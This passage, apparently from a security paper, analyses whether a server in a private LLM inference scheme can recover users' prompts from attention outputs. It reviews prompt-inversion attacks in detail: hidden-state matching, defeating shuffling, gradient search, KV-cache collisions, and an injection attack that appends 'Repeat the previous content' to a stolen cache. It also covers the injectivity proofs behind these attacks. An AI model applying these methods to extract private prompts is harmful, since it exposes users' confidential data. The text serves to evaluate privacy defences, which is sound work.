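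With 64 generated tokens, PILS exactly recovered 51% of held-out instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 24% for a version that used only the first step. The BLEU scores below are out of 100 and come from different models and prompts, so the differences between rows reflect more than the quality of the attacks.

| Attack | Attacker's information about the answer | Target model | Prompts | BLEU |
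|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-GPS (Tan and colleagues) | text | GPT-3.5-turbo | shared by real users | 3.4 |
| Inv2A (Ye and colleagues) | text | Llama 2 7B Chat | eight instruction datasets | 41.8 |
| *PTP* | text | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | short chatbot requests | 63.1 |
| *PTP* | text | Llama 2 7B Chat | short chatbot requests | 17 |
| PILS (Nazir and colleagues) | probabilities, 64 steps | Llama 2 7B Chat | instructions similar to the training data | 79.4 |
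| PILS (Nazir and colleagues) | probabilities, 64 steps | Llama 2 7B Chat | requests unlike the training data | 39.3 |

Later steps help because models tend to echo their prompts, and some parts of a prompt come up only well into the answer. This fits the idea that attention passes on what the model needs at the time, but it also means that longer answers reveal more. PILS did much worse on unfamiliar material, with 13% exact recovery in the last row of the table, although it recovered about 60% of programming requests that were also outside its training data. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to attack than Llama 2 Chat, and system prompts were harder still. PILS uses only the final result of each step, after the model has merged and processed the attention outputs from every layer, whereas the server in Petridish also holds the separate private outputs that produced that result.

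## The view that internal states give prompts away in practice

Researchers who study inversion attacks have a practical reason to distrust the information-loss argument, because attackers have repeatedly recovered prompts almost word for word from internal data that designers of private inference systems had assumed was too scrambled to read. None of the attacks below targeted Secure Partitioned Decoding, so their relevance depends on how closely the server's records resemble the data those attackers had.

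In 2025, a team showed that an attacker can search in minutes for an input that produces a given set of shuffled intermediate values. A year earlier, it could seem reasonable to assume that such a search was impractical. *PermLLM* (2024) describes a system that shuffles intermediate values before one party processes them in the clear. The attention scores alone have more than $2^{117}$ possible arrangements, and the paper concludes that the system leaks very little. It notes that an attacker with exponential computing power could try every possible input until one gives the same set of values, but treats this as a concern only under extreme conditions.

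### Matching hidden states one token at a time

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, consider an untrusted party that runs part of a model and sees the hidden state of every prompt token at some layer. This party is honest-but-curious and has the model's weights. The attack works because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it:

1. The attacker runs each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, up to the layer the observed states came from.
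2. One of the results matches the first observed state, which gives the first token of the prompt.
3. The attacker runs that token followed by each token in the vocabulary, and looks for a match with the second observed state.
4. The process continues until every state has a match.

A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^N$ possible prompts of length $N$, but this search needs at most $V \times N$ trials. For a 50-token prompt to Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, the search needs at most about 6.4 million trials, compared with roughly $10^{255}$ for trying every possible prompt.

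The matches are never quite exact, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, or even on the same graphics processor at different times. The attacker accepts any candidate whose state is within a set distance of the observed one, and uses 50 other prompts to choose that distance. To save time, the attacker has a language model rank the candidates by how likely they are to come next, and usually finds the right one after about 100 trials. Recovering a 50-token prompt takes around two minutes.

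*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), a preprint by the same team, reports results for 1,000 web texts of at most 50 tokens. The attack recovered every text perfectly from Gemma 2 2B at all six layers tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered all of them up to layer 16 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few failures mostly involved line breaks, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price", where the ranking put a wrong token first and the attacker accepted it too early. Smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens went about as well.

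### Why shuffling did not protect the states

Thomas and colleagues then adapted the attack to three kinds of shuffling. If a system shuffles the order of the hidden states, the attacker compares each candidate token with all of them. Only the first token's state could have come from a single token with no earlier text, so the attacker finds that one first. The attacker then finds the second token's state among those remaining, and so on. This recovers the original order because attention makes each state depend on the tokens before it.

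If the system shuffles the entries within each state instead, the attacker sorts the entries of the observed and candidate states before comparing them. An observed state of $(0.9, 0.2, -0.7)$ and a candidate state of $(0.2, -0.7, 0.9)$ both become $(-0.7, 0.2, 0.9)$. Pal, Choi and colleagues point out in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that a vector of 1,000 entries has about $10^{2567}$ orderings, but the attacker never has to work out which one the system used.

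Combining both tricks defeats a system that shuffles both ways. On another 1,000 prompts, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of them perfectly, depending on the model and layer. Thomas and colleagues have not shown that it works when a system can move any entry anywhere in the matrix.

They conclude that PermLLM and two similar systems, STIP and Centaur, are insecure. For PermLLM, that conclusion depends on who receives the shuffled values. Its designers give them to the user, who already knows the prompt, not to the model provider. STIP and Centaur are more exposed because they reveal shuffled states to the company that runs or develops the model. Both withhold the embedding table from the server, but many models reuse that table in their output layer, which the server has in shuffled form.

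STIP and Centaur also relied on a statistical theorem that a shuffled state is, on average, less correlated with the input than a single number computed from the input with random weights. They concluded that the shuffled state must be very hard to reverse. Thomas and colleagues reply that even a single number may be enough to recover the input, since the attacker only has to tell which vocabulary entry produced it. Different vectors usually give different numbers after such a calculation, though the team did not test an attack on these numbers. Gim and colleagues' argument has a similar weakness if it depends on how small a reply is, because a small message can still identify its source when there are only finitely many candidates.

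### Searching with gradients

Other researchers recover the whole prompt at once using gradient descent, which an attack on Secure Partitioned Decoding would probably also need. Many of them study *collaborative inference*, where several parties each run some of a model's layers. PETALS, a system from Hugging Face and Yandex, does this on volunteers' graphics processors.

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* considers a model split among four participants, where the last one is honest-but-curious and has all the weights. The paper reports that many different input vectors lead to nearly the same hidden states, and that most of these inputs correspond to meaningless text. An unconstrained search tends to get stuck on one of them. The attack uses the embedding table to steer the search away from such inputs, then checks which hidden states the candidate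 tokens produce. On travel reviews given to Llama 65B, it recovered 88.4% of the tokens, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. When the attacker knew the original model but not all the changes from fine-tuning, the attack alternated between estimating the prompt and estimating the missing weights, and still recovered 85.4%.

Dong, Meng and colleagues tested much longer prompts in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025). Their honest-but-curious attacker also has the weights and the hidden state of every prompt token. For early layers, their Embedding Recovery method uses plain gradient descent. It starts from a matrix of zeros and adjusts it up to 50,000 times to make the hidden states it produces match the observed ones. It then replaces each row with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

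This fails in deeper layers because the gradients grow too large, reaching about $10^{12}$ by layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. Token Basis Selection, developed for those layers, builds each row as a weighted sum of fixed vectors derived from the embedding table and adjusts the weights within a limited range. For Llama 3 8B, this leaves about 4,000 numbers to find per token, compared with more than 120,000 for an older method that gives every vocabulary entry its own adjustable number.

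Embedding Recovery exactly reproduced 53% of 479 prompts to Llama 2 7B, each at most 63 tokens long, from the internal states at layer 2. Token Basis Selection reproduced 48% from layer 8, 32% from layer 16, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from the last layer. Two earlier attacks that use only the model's outputs reproduced 25% and 16%.

The researchers attacked the 25 longest prompts in each of two medical and two programming datasets. They used the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and scored the results with *F1*, which combines the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack found with the share of the attack's output that belongs in the prompt. With the best settings, the average F1 score was about 97 out of 100 for the medical prompts and 92 to 95 for the programming prompts. The attack scored 86.88 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens.

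The attack made at least one error in every one of these long prompts to Llama 3. Some errors were stray words in other languages, and others were words with similar embeddings, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". Such errors hardly protect a patient's privacy, since a reader can still follow nearly all of the text. They matter more to an attacker who wants a password. The attack recovered more from some other models. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it exactly recovered 64% of the longest prompts in one programming dataset and 50% in the other. Dong and colleagues suspect the cause is an extra term that Qwen models add to their queries, keys and values, but they did not test this.

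An earlier text-only attack on a 384-token account of a family conflict produced a single question about coping with tension, while Token Basis Selection recovered nearly the whole account. This supports the idea that a server operator with internal data can learn far more about a prompt than someone who only reads the answer.

An attacker without the weights depends more on having suitable training data. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model to translate hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B into text. It exactly recovered 61% of short prompts resembling its training data, a larger share than their attacks using the weights recovered from Llama 2 7B. But when trained on general text, it did poorly on long programming prompts. The server in Secure Partitioned Decoding has the weights, so it could use the methods that need no training data.

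Researchers disagree about how much depth protects a prompt. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports over 90% accuracy for two of its three attacks, and finds that early layers leak more than later ones. Dong and colleagues' rate of exact recovery also falls with depth. But token-by-token matching worked almost perfectly at layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B. The models and prompts differ between these studies, but the most likely explanation is that deep states still contain the prompt and gradient descent has trouble recovering it. Failure to recover a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the states no longer contain it.

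Researchers who work on defences now treat it as established that internal states can give prompts away. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) train a model so that its intermediate results contain as little information about the prompt as possible. They report that this lowers attack success by up to 35% compared with existing defences.

### Why different prompts leave different states

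Token-by-token matching needs different texts to produce different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they almost always do. Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final hidden state of the last token in a prompt $s$, where $\theta_T$ stands for the model's weights after $T$ training steps. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

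$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called *injective*. The theorem has several conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and every layer has at least one attention head.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is *real-analytic*, which means that a power series describes it around every point. This holds for softmax and for common activation functions.
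- The starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the distance between their final states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Some weights separate the two prompts, for example those that make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. The weights that give both prompts the same state therefore form a set with no volume, and randomly chosen weights fall outside it with probability one. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

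Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the possibility that training pushed the weights into such a set. They show that a gradient descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume, except from starting points that have probability zero.

The theorem allows deliberately created exceptions, such as two vocabulary entries with exactly the same embedding, where swapping one for the other leaves the internal states unchanged. It also assumes that weights have unlimited precision, whereas actual models round them. As stated, it covers gradient descent with or without mini-batches, but developers usually train large models with Adam, which also uses running averages of past gradients.

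Experiments suggest that these gaps matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several well-known models. They counted two states as identical if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and found no such pair. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none matched. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no matches either.

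This weakens part of the information-loss argument. Averaging and normalisation map many inputs to the same output if the inputs can be any vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that transformers are invertible when the inputs are actual language, though not for arbitrary inputs. An attacker who wants a prompt only has to tell texts apart. However, the theorem covers complete hidden states, not the attention outputs that the private process returns.

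The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the hidden state at every position, which is more than the theorem requires. Like Thomas and colleagues' attack, it uses these states to find the tokens in order. It uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first, and needs at most $T \times V$ trials for a prompt of $T$ tokens. It still recovers each token correctly from a noisy state, as long as the error is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' states.

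SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, including ten made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered 50 prompts of ten tokens each from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. The theorem implies that the final state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

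### Reading the prompt's own cache

Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and the cached keys and values of the prompt's tokens. This cache is exactly what Secure Partitioned Decoding keeps from the server. The researchers tested three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using seven models with one to eight billion parameters.

The *inversion attack* undoes the multiplication that produced the cache. If $R$ is the rotation for a token's position, its embedding is

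$$x = k\,R^{-1}W_K^{-1} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = v\,W_V^{-1}.$$

This method needs invertible weight matrices, and it gives the tokens directly only in the first layer, where it perfectly recovered prompts to the original LLaMA 7B. It mostly fails on newer models that compress their keys and values, although Llama 3.2 1B was an exception because it compresses them less.

The *collision attack* compares the stolen cache with entries computed for candidate tokens. The attacker processes the candidates in batches of 256, most likely first, and stops when one is far closer to the stolen entry than the rest of its batch. In the basic attack, "far closer" means three standard deviations below the average distance. This rule sometimes accepts a wrong token, which affects every later comparison because the candidates no longer follow the right text. A better-prepared attacker first runs known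 prompts through the model to learn which distances to expect. This calibration raised recovery to nearly 100% when the attacker had the right weights, as the table shows. The table's scores measure shared wording on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Model under attack | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inversion | LLaMA 7B | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.062 |
| Inversion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
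| Collision, basic rule | LLaMA 7B | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.436 |
| Collision, basic rule | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.825 | 0.443 | 0.564 |
| Collision, learned distances | LLaMA 7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Collision, learned distances | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Collision, learned distances, base model's weights only | fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.868 | 0.122 | 0.479 |

In the last row, the attacker has the original Llama 3.1 weights but not those of the fine-tuned version under attack. An attack on Llama 2 7B using the weights of LLaMA 7B, which was trained separately, failed completely.

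A collision attack can recover the prompt from only one layer of the cache, so the private process cannot safely release even that much in readable form to the server's ordinary memory. Caches are large, and Luo and colleagues note that confidential computing services often move them out of protected memory on purpose to serve more users. They designed an obfuscation scheme called KV-Cloak for that situation. In Secure Partitioned Decoding, an operator with thousands of users would instead have to find protected memory for every user's private cache.

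In the *injection attack*, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content", and lets the model answer. The attack needs the cache from every layer. Its average wording score was 0.42, and it reached 0.69 on LLaMA 7B. It is less exact than a collision attack but often reveals what the prompt was about.

The injection attack is the most worrying of the three for Secure Partitioned Decoding because the attacker never has to see the keys and values. The model uses them only through attention, which the private process will compute for any query the server sends. So a dishonest server could process the added instruction itself, send the resulting queries to the private process and read the model's answer. Luo and colleagues' scores therefore give a rough idea of how well the planted instructions that Gim and colleagues worry about might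 work.

### What these attackers have that the server does not

Apart from the injection attack, all these methods use a separate vector for each prompt token. Even when a system shuffles these vectors, each one still belongs to a particular token, so the attacker can recover the tokens one at a time. The gradient-based attacks also compare their guess with an observed vector for every token, though they don't work through the prompt in order.

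In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues propose dividing the tokens among several computers and work out what happens when an attacker is missing some of these vectors. If the attacker sees the states of the first and sixth tokens but not those in between, it has to guess five tokens together before it can check any of them. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, that could take about $10^{27}$ runs of the model, or 30 billion years at one run per nanosecond.

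The server in Secure Partitioned Decoding has only averages over the whole prompt, not such a vector for each prompt token. An attacker therefore can't use the search of 6.4 million trials on a 50-token prompt, and blind guessing would again mean trying up to $10^{255}$ prompts. The server does get many different averages of the same tokens, from every layer and for every generated token, but none of these studies tested whether an attacker can use them to separate the tokens.

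## Do the attention outputs determine the prompt?

Many different prompt embeddings can give the same single reply if an embedding can be any matrix of numbers. Gim and colleagues call attention "many-to-one" in this sense in the fifth version of their paper. But only one prompt fits the records once the server has replies to enough different queries, or once the prompt has to consist of real tokens, at least if the machines calculate with unlimited precision.

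### What a single reply leaves open

For one attention head of size 128 and a prompt of 100 tokens, the private cache holds a key and a value for each token, or 25,600 numbers. The reply to one query contains only 129 numbers, 128 for the private attention output and one for its normaliser. If the keys and values can be any numbers, infinitely many caches give the same reply. For instance, if two tokens have equal attention weights, adding a vector to one token's value and subtracting it from the other's leaves the attention output unchanged.

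Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove a related result that seems to favour the information-loss argument. They ask whether a head's output determines its attention weights, which measure how much each token contributed. Let $a$ be the row of weights, and let $T$ be a matrix with one row per token, containing the token's value vector after the head's final multiplication. The head's output is then $aT$. A change $\tilde a$ to the weights goes unnoticed if

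$$\tilde a\,T = 0, \qquad \sum_i \tilde a_i = 0, \qquad a_i + \tilde a_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

For a head of size $d_v$, the first two conditions give at most $d_v + 1$ independent equations. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights, so when $n$ is larger than $d_v + 1$, at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent changes to the weights satisfy both conditions. The third condition only requires the changes to be small, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. With a head size of 128, at least 871 independent changes therefore satisfy all three conditions for a text of 1,000 tokens, while usually none do for a text of 100 tokens.

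The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that two prompts can produce the same reply. It keeps the values fixed and changes the weights as if they could be set freely. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), which reviews the proof and proposes another way to choose among the possible weights, also starts from a given input. The server in Secure Partitioned Decoding would have to recover the tokens, not the weights. To match the replies, a wrong set of tokens would have to produce both the weights and the values, and give the right reply to every query.

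In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a model produces its weights. A head computes its weights from scores, which are products of queries and keys, so the score matrix for a whole text can't have a rank above the key size. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a head with keys of size 64 on movie reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative weight matrices that satisfied the three conditions above. All of these required a score matrix of rank greater than 64, so the head could not have produced them. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, though still not always unique.

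Brunner and colleagues also have evidence that tokens can still be identified after they are mixed together. They studied BERT, a model in which each token attends to the words on both sides. By their measure, only 10.7% of the typical token's hidden state after the last layer came from the token itself. Yet a linear map, followed by a search for the nearest embedding, identified 93% of the tokens. This was easier than the server's task, because they had a hidden state for every token and searched only the tokens in the same sentence, 58 on average.

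### Why enough different queries remove the ambiguity

If the server could see the reply to every possible query, the replies would determine all the keys and nearly everything about the values. The argument below derives this from the attention formula rather than from experiments.

For each query $q$, the server receives $\gamma(q)$ and $A(q)$, and it can multiply them. If several tokens have the same key, group them together. Let $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_m$ be the distinct keys, $n_r$ the number of tokens with key $\kappa_r$, and $s_r$ the sum of those tokens' values. Then

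$$\gamma(q) = \sum_{r} n_r\, e^{q\cdot\kappa_r}, \qquad \gamma(q)A(q) = \sum_{r} e^{q\cdot\kappa_r}\, s_r.$$

The proof relies on the fact that exponentials with different keys are *linearly independent*. That is, if $\sum_r c_r e^{q\cdot\kappa_r} = 0$ for every $q$, then every coefficient $c_r$ is zero:

1. Choose a direction $u$ in which the numbers $a_r = u\cdot\kappa_r$ are all different. Two distinct keys give the same number only if $u$ is perpendicular to their difference. There are finitely many pairs of keys, so some direction avoids all these cases.
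2. Consider only the queries $q = tu$, where $t$ is a number. The sum becomes $\sum_r c_r e^{t a_r}$.
3. Divide by the exponential with the largest $a_r$ and let $t$ grow. Every other term shrinks to zero, so the coefficient of the largest term must be zero too.
4. Remove that term and repeat until no terms are left.

Suppose two caches return the same normaliser $\gamma(q)$ and attention output $A(q)$ for every query $q$. Subtracting one normaliser from the other gives a sum of exponentials that is zero for every $q$, so each key occurs equally often in both caches. The same argument, applied to each entry of $\gamma(q)A(q)$, gives the same $s_r$ for each key. In the first layer, the attacker can then identify the prompt's tokens by comparing the keys with those of every token in the vocabulary. This argument needs the normaliser because adding the same vector to every key leaves all the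 averages unchanged. If the normaliser is unavailable, the public cache can remove this ambiguity.

A second query can distinguish two pairs of tokens that have the same normaliser for the first query. Suppose the keys are one-dimensional and, for some query, one pair has exponentials 1 and 3 while the other has 2 and 2. Both normalisers are 4. Doubling the query squares each exponential, so the normalisers become 10 and 8.

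Haris and Onak (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, which studies how much memory a model needs. They prove that any method of reproducing attention outputs for arbitrary inputs needs memory on the order of $nd$ bits for $n$ tokens with keys and values of size $d$, provided $d$ is not too small compared with $\log n$. In the proof, they store an arbitrary table of $nd$ bits in the value vectors, one row per token, and give the tokens nearly perpendicular keys. To read a row back, they send a long query vector in the direction of that token's key, as a dishonest server could. For 100 tokens, the length they choose puts at least 99% of the attention weight on that token. The row can be read even if the outputs are only approximate.

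Attention therefore doesn't inevitably discard information about the prompt. But Haris and Onak's reader chooses every query, which an honest-but-curious server cannot do.

### How many replies it takes

A real server receives a limited number of replies. In the example with 100 tokens and a head size of 128, there are 25,600 unknowns and each reply gives 129 equations, so the server needs at least 199 queries. It can collect them faster in models that share keys and values between heads. As Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, each token then produces several queries for the same set of keys. In Llama 3 8B, four query heads share each key-value head, so 50 generated tokens provide the required queries. A one-paragraph answer to a 100-token question would be long enough.

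If an attacker allows arbitrary vectors, a system with fewer equations than unknowns will generally have infinitely many solutions. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, because repeated queries add no new constraints. The equations are also nonlinear, so they can have several separate solutions even when no equation is redundant.

*Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) contains a theorem that does give a guarantee. The theorem concerns an unordered collection of up to $n$ vectors with $d$ entries each. An observer sees only the sum of some function over all the vectors, for various settings of the function's parameters. If the function is analytic and not a polynomial, $2nd+1$ sums with random parameters determine the whole collection.

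Amir and colleagues developed their theorem for neural networks on sets and graphs, but it also applies to the normaliser, which is a sum over the keys of an exponential function with the query as its parameter. For 100 keys of size 128, the theorem requires 25,601 random queries, or about 6,400 generated tokens in Llama 3 8B. This is probably many more than necessary, because the method finds the keys from the normaliser alone, which is only one of the 129 numbers in each reply. Once the attacker has the keys, it can calculate the attention weights and solve linear equations to find the values.

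Both counts allow the keys to be any vectors, but a prompt's first-layer keys come from a finite vocabulary. Amir and colleagues prove that when the possible vectors form a finite or countable list, a single sum with random parameters is enough to tell different collections of them apart. In exact arithmetic, the normaliser for one random query would therefore distinguish any two prompts whose collections of keys differ. The server's queries aren't random and computers have limited precision, so this result is less useful as an attack than as a warning against using the size of the replies to judge how much they reveal.

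Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so we can also compare the prompt and the attention outputs in bits. Choosing one of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so a prompt of 100 tokens contains at most about 1,700 bits. Ordinary text contains far less information because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. One attention output of 128 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 2,048 bits. For every generated token, the private process returns 1,024 such outputs, one for each query head in each layer, which together can hold about 2.1 million bits.

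Having enough room is again necessary but not sufficient. If the outputs had less room than the prompts require, some prompts would have to share the same output. But even with enough room, different prompts can still produce the same output. For example, a 2,048-bit message that is always zero is long enough to encode the whole prompt but carries no information about it.

### What the model's own queries reveal

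The queries in an honest run come from the text of the answer, so they may be much alike. If they all lie in a small subspace, the attention outputs depend only on the components of the keys in that subspace. An attacker can't learn the rest of each key directly but may not need to, because the keys of different tokens will usually differ within the subspace too. The proof above uses only queries along a single line. But in practice, similar queries give similar outputs, and small errors can hide the differences between them.

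Zweiger and colleagues provide evidence that the model's own queries constrain the cache only loosely. To save memory, they replaced a long text's cache with a much smaller one. Their method keeps a small share of the original keys, assigns each a weight so that the normalisers match, and then calculates new values so that the outputs match too. The matching uses queries that the model produces when it repeats the text or answers questions about it. On some datasets, a cache 50 times smaller worked nearly as well as the original.

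On 2,010 questions about research papers, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.456 out of 1 with the full cache, 0.436 with a cache 5% of the original size, 0.317 with one 1% of the size, and 0.105 without the text. For most purposes, a cache with a twentieth of the keys behaved almost like the real one, so a server looking for any cache that roughly fits its records could easily find one that is badly wrong.

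The results are less informative about an attacker who considers only real text. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys* (2026), which adapts the method to standard software, explains that a kept key's weight makes it count as several copies, up to about twenty, to stand in for the missing keys. The values are also new, and almost certainly no actual prompt would produce such a cache, so an attacker who requires real tokens can reject it. Small caches also did worse on long, detailed patient records, the sort of prompt that most needs protection. This suggests that the model's queries draw on more of the cache for those records.

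If the attacker considers only real text, a different argument applies that needs no assumption about how varied the queries are. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost always leave different final hidden states. A prompt and its answer form one text, so the theorem also covers two different prompts followed by the same answer. The server computes its final hidden state from the answer's tokens, their positions and the private replies. If the replies were the same for both prompts in every layer, the server would reach the same final state for both. The theorem rules this out, so at least one reply must differ.

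This inference requires the server to process only one token, and it works with the queries of an honest run. The replies across all layers determine the prompt under the theorem's conditions, including exact arithmetic, with the same rare exceptions. The information-loss argument can therefore succeed only if rounding removes the differences between the replies for different prompts. The inference does not show how to find the prompt or how long the search would take.

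Word order accounts for about 525 of the prompt's 1,700 bits, since a hundred different tokens can appear in about $10^{158}$ orders. The first-layer attention outputs lose this information if the model doesn't encode positions. Rotary position embeddings preserve it in every layer. Even without them, word order affects the attention outputs in deeper layers, where the hidden states depend on the preceding tokens.

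### What rounding removes

Many models use *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by about half a percent. Suppose one prompt repeats a token 500 times and another repeats the same token 501 times. If positions are ignored, the average of the values is the same for both. If each exponential equals one, the normalisers are 500 and 501, but bfloat16 cannot represent 501 and rounds it to 500. A server that received the replies in this format could not tell the prompts apart. Storing the normaliser in 32 bits, as some attention software does, would be enough to distinguish them.

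*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that something similar can happen to a whole model. The paper compares a text with a copy that repeats the last token once. If information about position fades with distance, the final hidden states of the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, until a low-precision format can no longer separate them. The researchers also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. When the string reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one".

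Few prompts look like this, and Gemini did better when ones and zeros alternated. Nikolaou and colleagues found no matching states when they tested more ordinary prompts, but they mostly compared prompts without an answer after them. Two prompts followed by the same long answer may leave states that are closer together, since the final token then attends to a lot of identical text.

A token with a very small weight is harder to recover, but rounding doesn't always erase its effect. If a token has one ten-thousandth of the weight and the attacker guesses a different token in its place, each number in the predicted output changes by roughly one part in ten thousand. Most of the numbers still round to the same value, but some that were already close to a rounding boundary do not. On this rough estimate, about two of the 128 numbers would differ after rounding. With a weight of six millionths,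 about one number would differ in every seven outputs.

The server receives 1,024 outputs for each generated token, so these small differences could add up. But to use them, the attacker would have to reproduce the private process's calculations exactly. If the private outputs vary slightly from run to run, as Thomas and colleagues found hidden states do, that variation would probably hide differences this small.

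Tokens with similar keys are difficult to separate for another reason. For a query of 1, the normaliser for two one-dimensional keys of 0.99 and 1.01 differs by only 0.005% from the normaliser for two keys of 1, although each key differs by 1%. Amir and colleagues prove that the difference between two sums of this kind can never be guaranteed to be in proportion to the difference between the collections being summed. In one of their experiments with graphs, the results for different items were typically about 0.1 apart, but the closest were only about $10^{-7}$ apart. So an attacker is most likely to confuse prompts that differ in only one token, when the two alternatives have similar keys and values or when the answer's queries barely attend to that token.

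Rounding can occasionally reveal something about the prompt too, because computers can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) uses this effect to construct an attention layer that detects which of three different tokens came last. An attacker is unlikely to learn much from it in an ordinary model, whose weights weren't chosen to make the effect visible.

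## What the public cache of generated tokens adds to the attack

The server can search for a prompt that reproduces the private attention outputs, $A_{pvt}$, or one that reproduces the full attention outputs, $Y$, which also depend on the public cache. Gim and colleagues give an equation for each search. $Y$ gives the server no new information. Fitting $Y$ as well as $A_{pvt}$ can rule out more wrong prompts than fitting $A_{pvt}$ alone, but only because $Y$ also depends on the prompt's total weight, which the private process already sends to the server as the normaliser $\gamma_{pvt}$. The calculations below are inferences from the merging theorem, not results that Gim and colleagues report.

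### Two prompts with the same average

Suppose each token's embedding is a single number $x$, its key and value both equal $x$, and the model ignores positions. If the query is $\ln 3$, the exponentiated attention score is 1 for a token with $x = 0$ and 3 for a token with $x = 1$.

Compare prompt $P = \{0, 1\}$ with prompt $R = \{0, 0, 1, 1\}$:

$$A_{pvt}(P) = \frac{1\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 1}{1 + 3} = \frac{3}{4}, \qquad A_{pvt}(R) = \frac{2\cdot 0 + 6\cdot 1}{2 + 6} = \frac{6}{8}.$$

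Both averages are 0.75, although the normalisers are 4 and 8. More queries would not help an attacker who has only the averages, because both prompts give $e^q/(1+e^q)$ for any query $q$. Repeating every token doubles the top and bottom of the fraction. In a model without positions, the same would happen in the first layer if a user pasted a message twice.

Now add one generated token with $x = 0$ to the public cache. Its exponential is 1 and its value is 0, so the full attention outputs are

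$$Y(P) = \frac{3}{4+1} = 0.60, \qquad Y(R) = \frac{6}{8+1} \approx 0.667.$$

The generated token moves both results towards zero, but it moves $R$ less because $R$ has twice the total weight. The server knows the generated token's exact weight, so it can use this token as a reference to measure the prompt's weight.

### Recovering the normaliser

Let $w$ be the prompt's share of the total weight, $\gamma_{pvt}/(\gamma_{pvt}+\gamma_{pub})$. The merging theorem then becomes

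$$Y = wA_{pvt} + (1-w)A_{pub}.$$

An attacker who has $Y$, $A_{pvt}$ and the public cache can solve for $w$, and then for the normaliser:

$$w = \frac{Y - A_{pub}}{A_{pvt} - A_{pub}}, \qquad \gamma_{pvt} = \frac{w\,\gamma_{pub}}{1-w}.$$

In the example, $A_{pub} = 0$ and $\gamma_{pub} = 1$. For $P$, $w = 0.60/0.75 = 0.8$, which gives a normaliser of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. For $R$, $w = 8/9$, which gives a normaliser of 8.

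In a real attention head, $Y$, $A_{pvt}$ and $A_{pub}$ are vectors, typically with 128 entries. Every entry where $A_{pvt}$ and $A_{pub}$ differ gives the same $w$, apart from rounding errors, so the attacker can combine them:

$$w = \frac{(Y - A_{pub})\cdot(A_{pvt} - A_{pub})}{\|A_{pvt} - A_{pub}\|^2}.$$

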